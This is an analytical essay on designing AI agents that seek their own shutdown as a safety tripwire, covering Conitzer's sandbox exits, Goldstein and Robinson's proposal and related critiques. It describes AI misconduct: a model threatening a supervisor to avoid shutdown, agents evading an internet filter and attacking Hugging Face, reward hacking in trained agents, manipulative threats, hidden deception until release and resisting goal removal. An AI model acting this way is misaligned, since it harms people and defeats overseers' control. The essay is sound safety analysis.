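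Each worrying ability needs its own exit. For unrestricted internet access, Conitzer suggests a public website that ends the agent's run as soon as anybody visits it. The agent knows the address, so it would end its run as soon as it could get online or persuade a person to visit the site. With such an exit, the OpenAI agent that got around a filter on its internet access in September 2026 could have shut itself down instead of questioning an outside chatbot, if it had been given the goal of stopping. For the ability to manipulate people, the exit might be solving a set of puzzles about what other people think, as long as the puzzles are easier than real manipulation.

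The wording of the goal also matters. An agent whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose only goal is to shut down might do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

An agent with this kind of goal would want its tripwire to work, whereas an agent that wants to avoid detection works against tripwires that monitor it for dangerous plans. The off-switch game needs a person who judges correctly when an agent should stop and is willing to stop it. Conitzer doubts that people will reliably meet either condition.

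### Four assumptions

Conitzer asks what would have to be true for this design to guarantee safety. He treats capability as a list of scores, one for each skill. For every dangerous set of scores, there must be a lower set of scores for which four things hold:

- **Exits.** Any agent with at least the lower scores can get out of the inner sandbox.
- **No large jumps.** Developers will at some point try an agent whose scores lie between the lower set and the dangerous set, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
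- **A willing agent.** That agent will immediately get out and press the button.
- **Developers who stop.** They will then immediately stop creating stronger agents.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous agent, because before anyone reaches the dangerous scores, somebody tries an agent with an intermediate score, that agent presses the button, and development ends. Conitzer calls this an informal theorem and offers it mainly to show how much the design assumes.

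For the exits, people have to foresee every dangerous ability, because an agent that is superb at persuasion may be poor at breaking codes. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a forum post that sets out a similar idea, adds that no puzzle of the right difficulty may exist. One that a useful AI can't solve might be so hard that any AI able to solve it is already out of control. (Mr. Meeseeks is a cartoon character who exists only to finish a task and then vanish.)

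The second assumption is that capability grows in steps small enough for some model to land between the shutdown threshold and the dangerous level. Suppose hacking becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the inner sandbox opens at 60. Developers whose successive models score 50, 70 and 90 would see the 70 model shut down, but developers who go from 50 to 85 would get no warning. A single release can bring a large jump, as when METR's time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Testing partly trained versions would make the steps smaller.

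Conitzer's theorem assumes that developers will stop, but they have a poor record of doing so. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and then resumed. The theorem would no longer apply if even one company continued.

He also considers a more modest claim, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. This doesn't always hold either, because an AI that escaped control might by luck turn out to be good for people. The claim is plausible only if people would rather give up the chance of a good outcome than risk a harmful one.

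### The evidence from trained agents

None of the three papers reports an experiment. The closest evidence comes from simple agents that learned by imitation, where the sign of the reward mattered in roughly the way Martin and colleagues' result implies.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues studied a method in which one program learns to tell an agent's moves from an expert's, and the agent is rewarded for moves that look like the expert's. The software assigned a value of 0 to the end of an episode. One common reward formula is always positive, so the agent can collect more reward by delaying the end. In their example, the expert reaches the goal in two steps, while another route returns to the start once before reaching it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the detour. When rewards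 are mostly negative, agents often end the episode early instead of copying the expert.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports the same pattern in small gridworlds. With positive rewards, agents never learned the task and every episode ran to its time limit. Negative rewards worked best where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where an episode could end in other ways, agents given negative rewards ended it sooner but completed the task less often. Goldstein and Robinson's proposed bargain has the same weakness, since the agent works only while working is the easiest way to be shut down.

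Game-playing agents have also found such exits. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a light-hearted blog post in favour of shutdown-seeking, quotes several examples from a list kept by DeepMind researchers. One agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2, and another paused Tetris indefinitely. In a study that Conitzer cites, curiosity-driven agents instead avoided dying, even though death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar to give them much reward.

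These agents exploited a scoring rule, and none had to plan a way past a barrier. Their behavior shows that a reward can easily make a simple agent prefer to finish, but not whether a capable agent trained this way would keep that preference in new situations.

### Making people press the switch

The oldest objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that a shutdown-seeking agent will manipulate people into switching it off. Suppose finishing a month's work gives the agent a 90% chance of being shut down, while making a frightening threat gives it a 99% chance today. The agent would do better to make the threat. Most agents that make threats risk being switched off, but this agent wants that outcome, and carrying out the threat may work even better than making it.

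Today's models can already threaten people. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An agent whose goal is to be shut down could use similar threats to make the shutdown happen sooner.

Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of barrier design. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its developers switch it off, learn from the failure and change the set-up. They could also make bad behaviour less rewarding by cutting the agent's computing power until it is almost off but too weak to hasten its shutdown. They argue that the objection succeeds only if no barrier could ever work.

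Their reply deals well with agents that cause only a nuisance, but less well with an agent whose quickest way to get shut down is an irreversible act, because the developers learn of the problem only after the harm. People could promise to switch the agent off at its first threat, but then making a threat becomes the easiest way to get shut down, and the agent does no work. Goldstein and Robinson recognise this dilemma between an unsafe agent and a useless one.

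Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules out such agents because it requires that an agent not try to get its shutdown button pressed. Thorstad drops that requirement because he sees no reason to forbid an agent from encouraging its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

### Helpers, copies and staying off

Goldstein and Robinson distinguish a goal of temporary shutdown from a goal of permanent shutdown. An agent that wants to shut down temporarily might build defences to protect itself while it is off, especially if it has other work to return to. Goldstein and Robinson expect less of this from an agent that wants to shut down permanently. But that agent has to consider whether people will restart it, and it could gain by making sure that nobody is left to do so. If it regards every copy of itself as part of itself, it might try to destroy them all, along with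 whatever they run on.

A commenter on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* suggests that the best plan for an agent that wants to be shut down would be to create a successor that kills all the humans and then shuts down. The post's author replies that the agent would shut down as soon as it was barely able to, before it had time to develop such plans. That requires an agent that cares only about the next moment, and such an agent won't do a month's work to earn its shutdown.

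Goldstein and Robinson argue that an agent building a helper would face the same problem as people building an agent, so it would want a safe helper, probably one that also seeks shutdown. Salib makes a similar argument about successors, but the AI in that argument fears its successor because the successor could damage something the AI cares about. A shutdown-seeking agent loses nothing if its helper gets out of control after the agent has shut down, provided the helper never turns it back on.

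A developer could try to reward an agent for shutting down only if it leaves no helpers behind, but Gunter and colleagues note that it may be hard in practice to measure whether the agent has created any. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that switching off one system may not stop a wider process it has started.

Conitzer raises the possibility that an agent might help similar agents shut down before it shuts down itself. If it expects them to reason as it does, its own choice to help is evidence that they would help it. He suggests that a goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might prevent this.

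Selection favors agents without the goal, even if each agent is harmless. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and 10 of them have lost the goal in later training. If half of the remaining copies with the goal shut themselves down each day, about one of them is left after ten days, and the 10 without the goal make up nearly all of the copies still running. Users who find ways to suppress the goal, and developers who copy whichever version finishes the most work, would also increase the share of agents without it.

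### Operators who want the work done

A shutdown-seeking agent might spend all its time trying to get shut down. Conitzer thinks developers can avoid this by setting things up so that an agent that doesn't succeed soon does best to give up and work.

How soon it gives up depends on how much more it values shutdown than work. Suppose an hour's work is worth 1 unit to the agent and all its future work is worth 100. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it is able to solve the exit puzzle, and that if it is, each hour of trying has a 50% chance of success. Every failed hour makes it less hopeful:

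| Value of shutdown | Hours before the agent gives up | Rise in the value of its work that removes the wish to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4 | 3 times |
| 30,000 | 11 | 300 times |
| 3,000,000 | 18 | 30,000 times |

Conitzer is right that the waste can be small. A low value for shutdown is risky because an agent that becomes more than three times as productive would rather keep working. A very high value removes that risk and adds 14 hours of searching. But it also makes the agent willing to sacrifice far more of everything else, including people's safety, to reach the switch.

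People might come to depend on a powerful agent that works well for years, and then lose it when it solves its puzzle and shuts down. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an agent solves either immediately or never. People could also go back to a slightly weaker model, unless the shutdown was caused by something outside the agent, such as a widely reported discovery that gave the answer away. Anyone who deliberately published the answer could switch off every copy at once. Biyani and colleagues found a less drastic version of this weakness in models that obeyed planted stop requests.

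An agent that shuts itself down will alarm safety researchers and annoy paying customers. Its operators could study what happened before restarting it, or they could make the switch harder for it to reach. Conitzer warns that companies might keep making the switch harder to reach, each time accepting a slightly more dangerous agent, until one escapes by a route nobody had considered.

Thorstad places Goldstein and Robinson's work in a literature whose solutions, he argues, greatly reduce performance. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving an agent the goal of being shut down only during development, to test the training process safely, and giving the finished agent a different goal. This avoids the performance loss in use, but it also removes the safeguard, because the deployed agent doesn't seek shutdown.

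### How shutdown-seeking does on the four tests

A shutdown-seeking agent's feedback is negative by design, which is rare among the candidates, because getting better at escaping brings the agent closer to being off. But the effect isn't gradual. An agent just below the level needed to escape works as hard as ever, and one just above it stops, so the design is closer to a reactor trip that the agent triggers itself than to damping. In a graded version, each barrier the agent opened could cut its computing power by a tenth. That would make the next barrier harder to open, and the agent might settle at a lower level, as a reactor does. None of the three papers proposes this.

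The switch would act within seconds once the agent reached it, but the agent might first spend days preparing for its shutdown or making sure nobody could restart it.

The design has an advantage in independence that no other candidate has, because the agent may protect its own feedback. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal, since without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. The feedback also doesn't depend on anyone reading a sensor or making a decision at the critical moment.

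All of this depends on the agent learning the intended goal, and training could go wrong in many ways. An agent rewarded for pressing a button may come to value the button and disable the shutdown so that it can keep pressing. One that learned to value the number of shutdowns would want people to keep restarting it. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that stays on to collect reward for its preparations. Conitzer gives the example of a language model that was told earlier to complete every objective, and so might put off the shutdown until it had finished the secondary goal too. An agent might also learn to press the button whenever it meets one in training, but never look for one anywhere else.

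Commenters on the Meeseeks post argue that a developer who could reliably teach an agent to shut down cleanly, without creating helpers or causing damage, could use the same methods to teach it the useful task directly. The post expresses hope that shutdown is an unusually easy case, but nobody has tested which view is right.

A failure to learn the goal would also be hard to notice. An agent that never presses the button may be unable to reach it or may not want to, and either way it keeps working. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their design doesn't help against a dangerous agent that imitates a safe one until its developers release it. Developers could leave the button unlocked at random times during ordinary work and see whether the agent uses it. An agent that secretly preferred to stay on would then have to shut itself down to keep up the pretence. It would lose something significant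 if the shutdown were permanent, but almost nothing if it expected to be running again the next morning.

An agent that presses the switch stops completely, but its shutdown doesn't affect copies or helpers without the goal, or models from other companies. If nine of the ten leading developers adopted the design, the tenth developer's models would keep improving with no self-limiting feedback.
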